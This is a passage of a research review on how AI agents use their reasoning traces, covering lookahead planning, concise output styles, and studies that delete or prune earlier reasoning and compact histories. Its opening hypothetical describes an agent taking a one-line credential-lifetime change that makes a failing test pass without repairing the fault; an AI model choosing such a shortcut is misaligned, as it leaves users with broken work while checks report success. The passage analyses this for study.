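Suppose the login agent can either extend the credential's lifetime or repair the retry code. Extending the lifetime takes one line and makes the failing test pass immediately, so it might score 0.8, while the harder repair scores 0.3. The agent extends the lifetime, and the login fails again the next day. Always choosing the highest-scoring action can do arbitrarily badly, because the score doesn't reflect what happens later and the agent will never choose the repair, however valuable it turns out to be.

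Keeping several options open doesn't remove the problem. An agent that keeps its three best-scoring plans will still drop the good one at the first step if three bad plans score higher. Looking ahead can remove the problem, since an agent in this example that simulated the next day's login before choosing would see the failure.

Wang and colleagues tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. The right path always existed, and the agent could see all the links. The researchers deliberately added first steps that scored well but didn't help reach the answer. Their method, FLARE, simulates several paths three steps deep, compares the outcomes, takes one step and plans again.

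| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several options kept open | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to take the right first step, so the first choice caused most of the difference between them. These agents failed even though all the information they needed was in view. An agent that commits to a bad fix, struggles with it and then undoes it can therefore seem to have forgotten its plan when its memory is fine.

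The argument's weak point is its claim that written reasoning only scores the next step. A reasoning trace can also look ahead, as in "if I extend the lifetime, the retry will still fail tomorrow". Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that models can learn to do this. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a standard agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and one with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A model that reinforcement learning had trained to think reached 77.4% without any separate search.

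So the results are better evidence about what reasoning should contain than about whether agents can plan by reasoning. Writing more about the next step may add little, while a sentence about that step's consequences could prevent an early mistake. Most of these experiments used models from 2024, which had less training in reasoning than current ones.

### A concise style with exceptions

Four months after withdrawing the word limits, Anthropic (2026) added a built-in "Concise" style to Claude Code in version 2.1.237, released in the week of August 17. Users have to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Claude then starts with the result or answer and leaves out the introduction, step-by-step narration and closing recap. It is supposed to answer simple questions in one to three sentences and do the engineering work as thoroughly as before.

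The style does not shorten anything the user needs to act safely, including error reports, failing test output, security warnings and requests to confirm a destructive action. It also keeps explanations the user asks for in full. A rule like this might have saved the garden hose order if the agent had noticed the restriction. The documentation describes no fixed word limit on text between tool calls, but Concise removes much the same narration that the April instruction restricted.

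Concise applies to the main conversation and to copies of it. Most other agents that Claude starts to help with a task have their own system prompts, so their reports to the main agent keep their usual length. This avoids the risk in Cho and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt also shortened agents' messages to each other.

We don't know how well Claude Code's concise output style works. *Claude Code ships a concise output style, and I already had one* (Vonk, 2026) points out that Anthropic has published neither the wording of the instruction nor a measurement of the savings. Vonk also argues that narration gives users a chance to stop an agent before it makes a mistake. If an agent announces that it will change four files, the user can object first.

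### Can hidden reasoning replace visible text?

Developers can adjust an agent's reasoning and its visible text separately, so an agent can think at length and write little, or the reverse. OpenAI, for example, has one setting for reasoning effort and another for the length of visible text.

Visible writing and hidden reasoning seem largely interchangeable for working something out, since the model can read both as it continues. When GPT-5.4 had to give only the answer on GSM8K, it kept more of its accuracy than the other models, probably because it could still use hidden reasoning. This is modest evidence, though, because GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning and did only 12 points worse. Visible writing can also replace hidden reasoning. The Decoder reports that OpenAI recommended that prompts for GPT-5's minimal reasoning mode begin with a brief rationale and include clear status updates.

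Hidden reasoning can't replace visible text when someone else needs the information. The customer with the garden hose and HyperAgent's coordinator could use only what the agent told them. Some visible text is only for the reader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a short opening update on long tasks so that users see the first words sooner. Cutting that update might annoy the user without affecting the agent's work.

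How writing less affects what an agent remembers depends on what stays in its context. If the login agent's trace records that the clock is fine and the harness keeps the trace, the agent doesn't need to tell the user in order to remember it. If the harness deletes old traces but keeps visible messages, a remark such as "clock fine, checking the retry code" may be the only record left. At six words, that remark would have fitted well within Anthropic's 25-word limit.

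An experimenter could test this by running the same agent with and without a limit on visible text, first with its reasoning kept and then with its reasoning deleted. If visible text serves as a backup memory, the limit should do much more harm when the reasoning is deleted.

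## Do agents get worse when their earlier reasoning is deleted?

For two weeks in the spring of 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from some users' sessions. Anthropic normally keeps that reasoning in the history so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear the old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the server has dropped the session's cached results and has to process the whole history again, so a shorter history means less to process. Because of the bug, the program cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block.

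If the user sent a message while Claude was using tools, the bug deleted even the reasoning behind Claude's current work. Claude kept going, but users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Because the history had changed, requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

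The working-memory hypothesis predicts these symptoms, and the users who reported them didn't know that anything was missing. But Anthropic didn't publish any measurement of the harm, and the lower default effort was also in effect for all but the last three days of the bug. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which were probably longer than average and more likely to go wrong anyway.

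### What deletion can show

Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning tests the memory hypothesis more directly than telling it to be brief, because an agent told to be brief may never work something out. With deletion, the model thinks at full length and loses the text afterward. If it does worse on later turns, it was probably using the old text.

The test is imperfect, partly because models may write more to make up for the deleted reasoning. Deletion also leaves a history of tool calls with no reasoning before them. A model that never saw such histories in training might behave strangely even if it didn't need the deleted text.

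### Models that do better with their reasoning

The largest published gains from keeping reasoning come from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, which tested its open-weight model M2 with and without the reasoning from previous rounds:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
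| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The pattern partly fits the memory hypothesis. The difference is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's work is saved in files it can reread. It is much larger on BrowseComp, where an agent searching the web has to remember which leads it has ruled out, and on Tau²'s simulated customer-service conversations.

MiniMax gives no margins of error, and the difference on SWE-bench Verified is only 11 tasks out of 500. It published the figures to persuade developers to send M2's reasoning back to the model, which many were failing to do. The later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes an experiment that removed earlier reasoning before every call to the model. It reports particularly large gains in deep search and software engineering when the reasoning was kept, but gives no numbers. The 2025 figures support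 the claim about deep search but not the one about software engineering.

MiniMax itself doesn't keep the agent's full history on long searches. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, when a BrowseComp session uses more than 30% of the maximum context, the test harness drops all the agent's replies and tool results so that the search can continue. The newer M2.7 scored 77.8 under this rule, but because it is a different model, we can't tell from its score whether the resets helped.

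He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, found smaller gains in a more controlled setting. They trained small Qwen models to solve problems by alternating between thinking, running code and reading the output. They compared a version that kept its earlier thinking with one that kept only the tool outputs. Keeping the thinking helped on all seven benchmarks, six of them in maths. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy was 30.0% with the earlier thinking and 25.8% without it. The relative gains were 11.6% on AMC 2023, another maths competition, and 3.2% on the easier MATH-500.

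The AIME has 30 problems and the researchers averaged eight attempts at each, so the gain is from 62 to 72 correct attempts out of 240, which could be luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for all seven benchmarks moving the same way, but none of them tests a long session, and the training examples averaged only about four steps.

The same experiments help separate the effect of thinking from the effect of keeping earlier reasoning. A version trained without written thinking scored about 14% on the 2025 AIME. Thinking at each step and then discarding the reasoning raised the score by about 12 points, and keeping it added another four. Most of the benefit in these short sessions therefore came from the thinking itself.

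He and colleagues also varied how many tokens the model could use to think at each step. Accuracy rose with the limit and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. With a very low limit, the model could do worse than the version that didn't think at all, because its reasoning was shallow or cut off. So thinking too little can harm a model trained to think at every step, even when none of its earlier reasoning is deleted.

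OpenAI has published a similar result for GPT-5. OpenAI's newer programming interface keeps reasoning between calls, which the older one drops. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, attribute a 5% better score on Tau-Bench purely to the preserved reasoning. The Decoder reports that the score rose from 73.9% to 78.2%. The gain is much smaller than M2's on the related Tau² benchmark.

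Keeping earlier reasoning doesn't always help. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, which studies an agent pursuing a goal in conversation, keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's old reasoning lowered the average score on three tasks and raised it on a fourth, from 0.51 to 0.57. The model wrote less reasoning per decision on two tasks and more on the other two, so it didn't consistently use the old reasoning in place of new reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found that deleting all thinking raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718 on 80 software, office, security and web tasks.

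### Eight models and the same deletion

These studies used different models and tasks. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied the same deletions to eight open models. They did this because some services switch model providers in the middle of a session. These services usually strip the earlier reasoning traces, since a provider often can't read or won't accept another's.

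The tasks came from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the benchmark Qi used for his single tool calls. Each session has two to eight user requests, and each request can lead to several tool calls. The paper calls a request and all the work that follows from it a "turn". Five models ran all 794 tasks, and three others ran 200 of them. Each of the eight models ran three times under each of three conditions, for 72 runs in total.

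Suppose a session has five requests and the model is working on the fifth. The conditions differ in what it can read:

- **Retention:** the reasoning from requests 1 to 4.
- **Cross-turn deletion:** no reasoning from earlier requests.
- **Mid-session deletion:** the reasoning from requests 3 and 4, because the software removes the first 40%.

In every condition, the context still contains all the tool calls, their results, and the model's reasoning on the current request, so the deletion is milder than the Claude Code bug at its worst. An automatic checker scores each session without being given its condition. The table shows the success rates, with 95% intervals for the effect of deleting all the earlier reasoning.

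| Model | Kept | All deleted | First 40% deleted | Effect of full deletion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | −51.3 (−55.3 to −47.2) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | −16.5 (−20.1 to −13.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | −1.3 (−3.9 to +1.3) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | +0.1 (−4.1 to +4.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | +0.2 (−2.6 to +3.0) |
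| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | +0.5 (−2.2 to +3.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | +3.1 (+0.4 to +5.8) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | +3.9 (+2.9 to +5.1) |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Of the three models with 32 billion parameters, Baichuan-M2-32B lost nearly all its ability to do the tasks, while the other two hardly changed. Baichuan-M2-32B is a reasoning model that Baichuan trained on medical, general and mathematical data. (It is unrelated to MiniMax-M2.) It solved the task in 309 of 596 sessions when its earlier reasoning was kept, and in 3 of 573 when the reasoning was deleted. Its success rate fell by between 47 and 54 percentage points in each of the three runs.

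The gain for R1-Distill-14B is statistically clear, but it is weak evidence about useful agents because the model could hardly do the tasks under any condition. It solved 17 of 1,852 sessions with its earlier reasoning and 92 of 1,892 without it.

The size of the loss also varied by task. Baichuan-M2 lost 64.7 points on the basic tasks but only 7.8 on tasks where a function the agent needed was missing. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the missing function, which limits how well the agent can do in any condition.

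### Compensation, looping and quiet failure

Li and colleagues also recorded how often a session repeated a tool call with the same arguments. This is a looser measure than ten identical calls in a row, and many sessions met it with nothing deleted, including 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's. They use this measure, the success rates and the tool-call logs to describe three reactions to deletion.

**Compensation** is when the agent redoes lost work and still succeeds. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed six calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, and passed both times. On another, it needed just one extra call. A success rate would not measure any of these extra calls.

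**Looping** is when the agent repeats itself without making progress. Deleting the first 40% of R1-Distill-14B's reasoning raised the share of its sessions with a repeated call from 16.8% to 66.4%. In one session, the model listed the contents of a directory 418 times.

In **quiet failure**, success falls by at least 15 points but repeated calls increase by less than 10. Baichuan-M2 and GLM-Z1-9B both failed this way. On one task, Baichuan-M2 made four calls and got the right result when it had its reasoning, but changed directory once and stopped when it didn't. GLM-Z1-9B repeated itself less after deletion, in 7.8% of sessions, down from 15.0%.

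A developer who checked only for loops would miss the two models that deletion harmed most. The two software agents that Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested differed from each other in much the same way.

The evidence for compensation is weaker than for the other two. It comes from matched sessions of one model, and Qwen3-8B's overall share of sessions with repeated calls rose by only 1.7 points. A session that made 410 calls when six were enough could also be a loop that happened to end well, rather than compensation.

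### A scaffold or a store?

Li and colleagues use these reactions to argue about what old reasoning does for an agent. It could be a store of content from which the model retrieves earlier results, or what they call a continuity scaffold, a structure that keeps the model on its own track whatever facts the reasoning contains. They argue that losing more of a store should do more harm, while losing a scaffold should leave the agent disoriented.

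They offer three pieces of evidence for the scaffold. In a separate experiment on 200 tasks, they deleted different shares of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning:

| Share deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 56.5% | 53.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 55.0% |

Success didn't fall as more reasoning was deleted, and it made little difference whether the deleted half was continuous or random. The looping and quiet failures also look like disorientation. R1-Distill-14B looped far more after losing the first 40% of its reasoning than after losing all of it, when only 22.7% of sessions contained a repeated call. It's hard to explain why losing less would do more harm if the reasoning acts as a store of information.

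The experiment that deleted different shares of the reasoning is weak evidence, because it used a model that deletion didn't harm. If Qwen3-32B never needed its old reasoning, its results would stay flat whether the reasoning serves as a store, a scaffold or neither. Baichuan-M2 would be the right model for this test, and its results in the main experiment do get worse as more reasoning is deleted, from 51.8% to 14.7% to 0.5%. The middle figure is a little doubtful, because the paper counts 632 valid sessions, while 200 tasks run three times should give at most 600. Even if the reasoning is a store, results needn't fall in proportion to the share deleted, because one deleted line might hold the only finding that matters.

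Like R1-Distill-14B, GLM-Z1-32B did worse when only part of its earlier reasoning was deleted than when all of it was. It lost 5.3 points when the first 40% was deleted, but 1.3 when all of it was. A broken scaffold could explain this, or these models may cope with a history in one consistent format but struggle when the format changes partway through.

Baichuan-M2's collapse is also hard to explain as forgetting. The sessions were short, and the context still contained every earlier tool call and result. An agent that had lost only its earlier reasoning would have to reread or repeat some work, but it would still succeed sometimes. The fall to half a percent looks more like the model stopped working properly.

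### Two studies of Qwen3 disagree

Earlier in 2026, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues) reached a different conclusion about Qwen3 on the same benchmark family. It found that keeping old reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3–5%, and it reported gains of 2–5% for reasoning models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and ran each condition three times.

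| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 models | 4B and 8B | 8B, 14B and 32B |
| Effect of keeping old reasoning | About 3–5% better | 0.2 to 3.1 points worse |
| Reasoning on the current request | Unclear whether it was always kept | Always kept |
| Layout of the history | The model's native message format, shown with old reasoning in place | The model's official template |

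Chance could account for part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ sessions:

SE = 100·√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂).

With both rates near 40% and 200 sessions per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 9.6 points. Reducing it to three points would take roughly 2,050 sessions per condition. The researchers' earlier run on 40 tasks shows how small samples can mislead. It suggested that deletion lowered GLM-Z1-32B's rate by ten points, but the drop was 1.3 points in the full experiment.

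Even the full experiment's intervals may be too narrow. With its reasoning kept, Qwen3-8B solved 231, 286 and 302 of the 794 tasks in its three runs, or 29%, 36% and 38%. Under the formula, most runs should fall within about three points of the average. Liu and colleagues also found that scores on the multi-turn tasks could vary by about 3% with the random seed alone. So three runs can't rule out that Qwen3-8B gains 3% from keeping its reasoning. But Li and colleagues found no gain from retention in any of the three Qwen3 models, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

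A more troubling possibility is that the Qwen3 models in the larger study never received the reasoning they were supposed to keep. A chat template is a program that turns a list of messages into a model's input text. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's official template keeps the reasoning that follows the latest message from a real user, as opposed to a tool result, and removes all earlier reasoning.

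Li and colleagues passed every request through each model's official template. If they used Qwen3's template unchanged, it would have removed the earlier reasoning even in the retention condition, so the model would have read essentially the same kind of history as in the deletion condition. Neither study mentions this possibility, and Li and colleagues don't report checking that the retained reasoning reached the model.

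This conjecture would explain why deleting reasoning had roughly no effect on any of the three sizes of Qwen3, or at any share deleted in Qwen3-32B. The session with 410 calls could be an unlucky run, since the researchers sampled the model's outputs with some randomness. Qwen3-14B's apparent gain from deletion would have to be chance, which is plausible given how much the runs of Qwen3-8B varied.

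Liu and colleagues probably avoided the problem, because their diagram of the template shows the old reasoning still in place. They may also have deleted more reasoning. The diagram shows a tool call from an earlier request with its reasoning removed, but not whether they also removed reasoning between tool calls on the current request. If they did, the agent lost its reasoning in the middle of a task, when it was most likely to need it.

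Other differences between the set-ups could easily have a larger effect than deleting earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues added a few instructions for multi-turn tasks to the system prompt, and Qwen3-4B's score rose from 22.7% to 37.2%. Repeating the original prompt to match the new one's length made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the content of the new instructions. An agent with clear instructions about when to stop and how to handle errors may also depend less on its old reasoning, though nobody has tested this.

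### Do models just need the history they trained on?

A simple explanation for the conflicting results is that each model works best with the kind of history it saw in training. This fits several of the models:

| Model | History it was built for | Effect of deleting old reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Reasoning kept | 2.2 to 23 points worse |
| DeepTool | Reasoning kept | Worse on all seven benchmarks |
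| R1-Distill-14B | Reasoning discarded, if it follows DeepSeek's advice to developers | 3.9 points better |
| Qwen3 | Reasoning discarded after each request | Worse in one study, about the same or better in the other |

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes training M2 on examples in which thinking, actions and tool results alternate, with the complete output of each turn carried into the next. He et al. also trained DeepTool with its earlier thinking still in its context. Deleting earlier thinking both removes information and leaves these models with a kind of history they weren't trained on, so we can't tell which one made their performance drop.

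The best evidence that format matters by itself comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave three Qwen models the same conversation history in two layouts, with nothing deleted. One layout used separate messages in the model's native format, and the other put the whole history in a single long user message. The models scored about 6–8% higher with the native format. If changing the layout can lower scores that much, a 3–5% gain from keeping reasoning doesn't have to come from the content of the reasoning.

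Some results don't fit this explanation. Qwen3's template discards old reasoning between requests, yet Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 did better when that reasoning was kept. GLM-Z1-9B lost 16.5 points when old reasoning was deleted, while GLM-Z1-32B, from the same family and presumably with similar training, lost only 1.3. A larger model may tolerate an unfamiliar history better, but Baichuan-M2 is as large as GLM-Z1-32B and its performance collapsed. The evidence from MiniMax-M2 is ambiguous too, because MiniMax's training system also supports agents that cut or rewrite their own histories.

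The format explanation and the memory hypothesis can also both be true. A model that keeps its old reasoning throughout training can learn to leave findings there, while one whose old reasoning is always deleted has to learn to put what it needs into its visible messages or files, or to look things up again. Each could then do well in the format it was trained on and badly in the other.

An experimenter could test whether an agent needs the content of its old traces or only their format by replacing each trace with one of similar length from an unrelated task. An agent that only needs the format would perform as before, provided the unrelated text didn't mislead it, while an agent that uses its traces as memory would start repeating work. The opposite test would delete the traces but copy their findings into the visible messages, which should restore the performance of an agent that needs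 the findings but not one that needs the format. Li and colleagues list summarising the reasoning before deleting it as an option for developers, but they haven't measured how well it works.

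## When can an agent do without its earlier reasoning?

When the harness deletes an agent's earlier reasoning, some models are affected more than others, but the damage should also depend on what the deleted text contained. The externalisation hypothesis is that a reasoning trace matters only while it is the only place that holds a conclusion the agent still needs. Once the conclusion is in a file, code or a tool output, it is externalised state, and the agent can do without the trace.

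In the login repair, if the trace were deleted on turn 2, the agent would have to work out again why the test fails. Two turns later, with the repair saved in `auth.py`, deleting the same trace would do little harm. But the file doesn't record that the clock is fine, or why the agent repaired the retry code instead of extending the credential's lifetime. Agents record their conclusions outside the trace one at a time, so part of a trace can be redundant while the rest is still needed.

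*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* states a condition under which deletion is harmless. Let W be the deleted reasoning and Z everything that stays in the history. If the agent chooses each action a with the same probability either way,

π(a | Z, W) = π(a | Z),

then deleting W can't change the outcome. This is true almost by definition, but a related result covers deletions that do change the agent's choices a little. If deletion shifts at most a share ε of the probability from some actions to others at each step, the success rate over K steps changes by at most

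1 − (1 − ε)^K.

As with accuracy per step, small changes can add up. If ε is 1% and K is 100, the total change can be at most 63 percentage points, though it could be far smaller.

### A gain from one kind of task

The same paper, from September 2026, tested a pruning method on 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and the web. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After each step, a smaller Qwen model rated how predictable each paragraph of the agent's reasoning was, using the entropy of its own next-token predictions:

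h = −Σ p(v)·log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the probability it gives to token v. If it is certain of the next token, h is 0 bits, and if it is torn equally between two, h is 1 bit. The software replaced the most predictable 80% of paragraphs with a marker and kept every tool call and output. The idea is that a paragraph another model could have guessed from the context adds little to it.

| Domain | Tasks | Score, full reasoning | Score, pruned | Input tokens |
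|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 77.0 | 70.6 | +6.4% |
| Office | 50 | 81.8 | 77.6 | −2.5% |
| Security | 60 | 47.8 | 70.7 | −35.2% |
| Web | 70 | 72.1 | 69.9 | −37.2% |
| All | 260 | 69.9 | 71.8 | −25.5% |

The average rose only because of the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, it fell from 76.5 to 72.1. The drop was largest on coding tasks, although the hypothesis predicts that coding agents would be among the least affected because their work ends up in files.

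The gain in security is also hard to attribute to careful choice of what to delete. In a follow-up on 80 tasks, the researchers tried seven ways of deleting reasoning, and all of them raised the security score by 17 to 29 points. Even deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised it by 20 points. Across all 80 tasks, that small deletion also cut total input by 54%, far more than the deleted text could account for, so the runs must have gone very differently.

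The researchers call this "trajectory amplification", meaning that a small edit changes the next action, which changes everything that follows. But an unrelated fault in the unpruned runs, such as getting stuck on security tasks, would produce the same pattern. The pruning also stopped whenever the history exceeded the 42,000 tokens the Qwen model could read, so the results are weaker evidence about very long sessions.

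### Recent reasoning and saved work

The paper's controlled tests address the hypothesis more directly. The researchers froze an agent partway through an office task and let it continue with different parts of its reasoning:

| Reasoning in the context | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All but the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

Older reasoning added nothing as long as the agent had its latest reasoning, which probably contained its current plan. When the latest reasoning was deleted, older reasoning still helped, perhaps because the agent could partly reconstruct the plan from it. But these scores are unstable. In another test with the same starting score of 0.872, deleting all the reasoning gave 0.815 instead of 0.675. That difference is larger than the effect of deleting the latest reasoning.

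In a separate test, the agent had already saved the relevant code to disk. Clearing its reasoning then left the score unchanged at 0.759, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the agent then wrote 2.5 times as much new reasoning as it did with the old reasoning in place. The saved code was enough to finish the task, but the agent apparently had to work out again what the code was for or what to do next.

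Tool outputs can store information in the same way. When the agent could still see an error message from an earlier command, it went straight to editing the code in all nine trials. When the researchers hid the message, it ran another command in all nine and got the same error. Hiding the message added one step, because the agent could easily reproduce the error.

The researchers also examined 265 points in ordinary runs from 31 tasks. For each point, they recorded whether the agent had a conclusion that existed only in its reasoning, and whether it later rederived something, reasoned further or changed its plan. They call this later behaviour "future risk", and it followed 35 of the 52 points with an unsaved conclusion (67.3%) and 77 of the 213 points without one (36.2%).

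The stage of the task could explain much of this correlation. The login agent has an unsaved diagnosis on turn 2, when it still has to write the repair. By turn 4, it has saved the repair and only has to run the tests. It would reason more after turn 2 than after turn 4 even if it never forgot anything. Comparing points within the same task reduced the difference to 19.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 37.1. That comparison rules out differences between tasks as an explanation, but not differences between early and late stages of one task.

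### What 9,400 coding runs lost

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues randomised what they deleted, which allows firmer conclusions about cause. Their October 2026 study covers 9,400 runs of two coding agents on 100 tasks, with 42 ways of deleting text and five sets of runs with nothing deleted. They varied what they deleted, how much, and when (at once or after two turns). The table shows the tasks the agents solved when the researchers deleted all of one kind of text, with the change in median run length in brackets.

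| Deleted text | When | Mini-SWE-agent | Trae |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning | After two turns | 74 (+11%) | 72 (−4%) |
| Reasoning | At once | 75 (+105%) | 77 (+35%) |
| Tool output | After two turns | 69 (+19%) | 70 (+73%) |
| Tool output | At once | 14 (+476%) | 0 (200-turn cap) |
| Whole turns | After two turns | 59 (+98%) | 43 (200-turn cap) |
| Whole turns | At once | 2 (+433%) | 0 (200-turn cap) |

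Deleting reasoning after two turns made no clear difference to success or run length. These agents seem to have used their reasoning for a turn or two and then no longer needed it. Deleting it immediately is much harsher, but both agents still solved as many tasks as before. Under immediate deletion, the login agent, for example, would run the test with a shortened credential lifetime and then get the result without any record of why it had run the test.

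They did so by doing more work. Deleting reasoning immediately lengthened the median run by 105% for Mini-SWE-agent and 35% for Trae, and nearly doubled the share of reads that repeated earlier ones. The agents also wrote up to five times as much reasoning per turn. When the deletion came two turns later, they wrote up to twice as much and didn't consistently reread more. An agent can therefore replace lost reasoning by reasoning again or by rereading the material it had reasoned about.

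Losing tool output did far more harm than losing reasoning, partly because there was much more of it to lose. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't match the number of tokens deleted, so the comparison doesn't prove that a token of tool output matters more than a token of reasoning. Deleting tool output immediately is also a special case, since the agent never gets to read any file or test result.

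The runs with partial deletion show more clearly what agents do when they lose information. The software chose at random which outputs to delete, so the deleted outputs should have been as useful on average as the kept ones. Agents reread the deleted outputs 1.5 to 5 times as often as the kept ones, which is strong evidence that they were replacing lost information rather than rereading aimlessly. Agents also reread material from more than two turns back. With nothing deleted, the median gap between reading something and rereading it was 12 turns for Trae and 6 for Mini-SWE-agent.

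Deleting whole turns once they were two turns old hurt performance much more than the separate losses would suggest. Trae solved about 3 fewer tasks without its old reasoning and 5 fewer without its old tool output, but 32 fewer without either. This could be because the agent can use either one to make up for losing the other, by inferring what a file said from its notes or repeating its reasoning from the file. That would fit the externalisation hypothesis well. It could also be because deleting whole turns removed the tool calls, which left the agents with no record of what they had tried.

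Both this study and the pruning study found that old reasoning can often be discarded, but both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the finding may not extend to other models. All the tasks here were also software repairs, where much of an agent's progress is saved in the files.

### When deletion costs more than it saves

When all input tokens were priced the same, deleting old text after a two-turn delay cost less than keeping the full history in 26 of 42 evaluations. When cached tokens were priced at a tenth of the full rate, it cost less in none of them. At that cached rate, deleting all the old reasoning after the delay raised the estimated cost by 44% for Mini-SWE-agent and 22% for Trae. Deleting it immediately quadrupled Mini-SWE-agent's estimated cost.

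The reason is that each deletion breaks the cache from that point on. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens of reasoning and 1,500 of tool output, and the harness deletes each turn's reasoning once two newer turns have followed. The server then has to reprocess that turn's 1,500 tokens of tool output and all 2,000 tokens of the next turn. (The latest turn is new anyway.) If a cached token costs a fraction c of the full price, the deletion adds the cost of 3,500(1 − c) full-price tokens now and saves 500c on each later call. It pays for itself after

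3,500(1 − c) / 500c = 7(1 − c)/c

further calls.

| Cached price, as a share of full price | Calls needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 63 |
| 2.5%, as on Claude Fable 5.2 | 273 |

The median runs in the study lasted 31.5 and 42.5 turns without deletions, so at a tenth of the price, most deletions did not have time to recover their cost. The calculation also leaves out the extra reasoning that agents write after a deletion.

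Deleting reasoning rarely and in bulk should work better. If the harness waits until turn 50 and then removes all 25,000 tokens of reasoning, it has to reprocess about 75,000 tokens, which is three per deleted token instead of seven. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the deletion pays for itself after about 27 calls.

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the same direction in *Beyond Token Savings*, which compared 65 ways of shortening an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs. When a Qwen model repaired software, clearing old tool outputs only when the history passed a size limit cut the bill by 29%, while clearing them after every step cut it by 5%. Success rates were similar, at 53.7% and 51.3%. On command-line tasks, some methods used a third as many tokens as keeping the full history but took 20% to 80% longer.

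Deleting old reasoning costs least when the cache has already expired, which is why Anthropic tried clearing it from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Deletion can also be worth the expense when the context window is nearly full, but at that point many harnesses replace the history with a summary (compaction).

### A summary that never arrived

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a command-line agent at Tencent in which compaction failed. The requested summary length didn't fit the space allowed for the context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The software then kept a short fragment of the history instead. The agents repeated work they had finished, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time.

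The working-memory hypothesis predicts these symptoms, but the agents lost almost everything, including tool calls and outputs, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of losing reasoning alone. The increase in turns is also ambiguous, because the average number of turns doubled in the team's main training run while the agent got better at its tasks.

The failure was easy to miss because training kept producing runs and rewards. Yang and colleagues point out that a length penalty would not have solved the problem, because it wouldn't have restored the missing history. A developer who notices that an agent's runs are getting longer should check what remains after compaction before training the agent to be brief.

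### Starting again from the saved files

Whether a working summary can replace a verbose history depends on how much of the agent's progress is already saved elsewhere. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by interrupting successful runs a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The 200 tasks covered web search, software repair and office work, and the agent had solved each one in all three attempts. After each interruption, one of 12 models condensed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from that summary with no more actions than the first run had needed from that point.

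On average, only 56.7% of the continued runs succeeded, rising to 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures may come from the strict limit on actions, since an agent that takes a slightly longer route fails even if its summary is perfect.

The researchers also had the agent continue with no summary. The table shows success rates by how far the first run got. "Saved files" means the agent started with the repository as the first run left it.

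| Starting point | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, saved files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, saved files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

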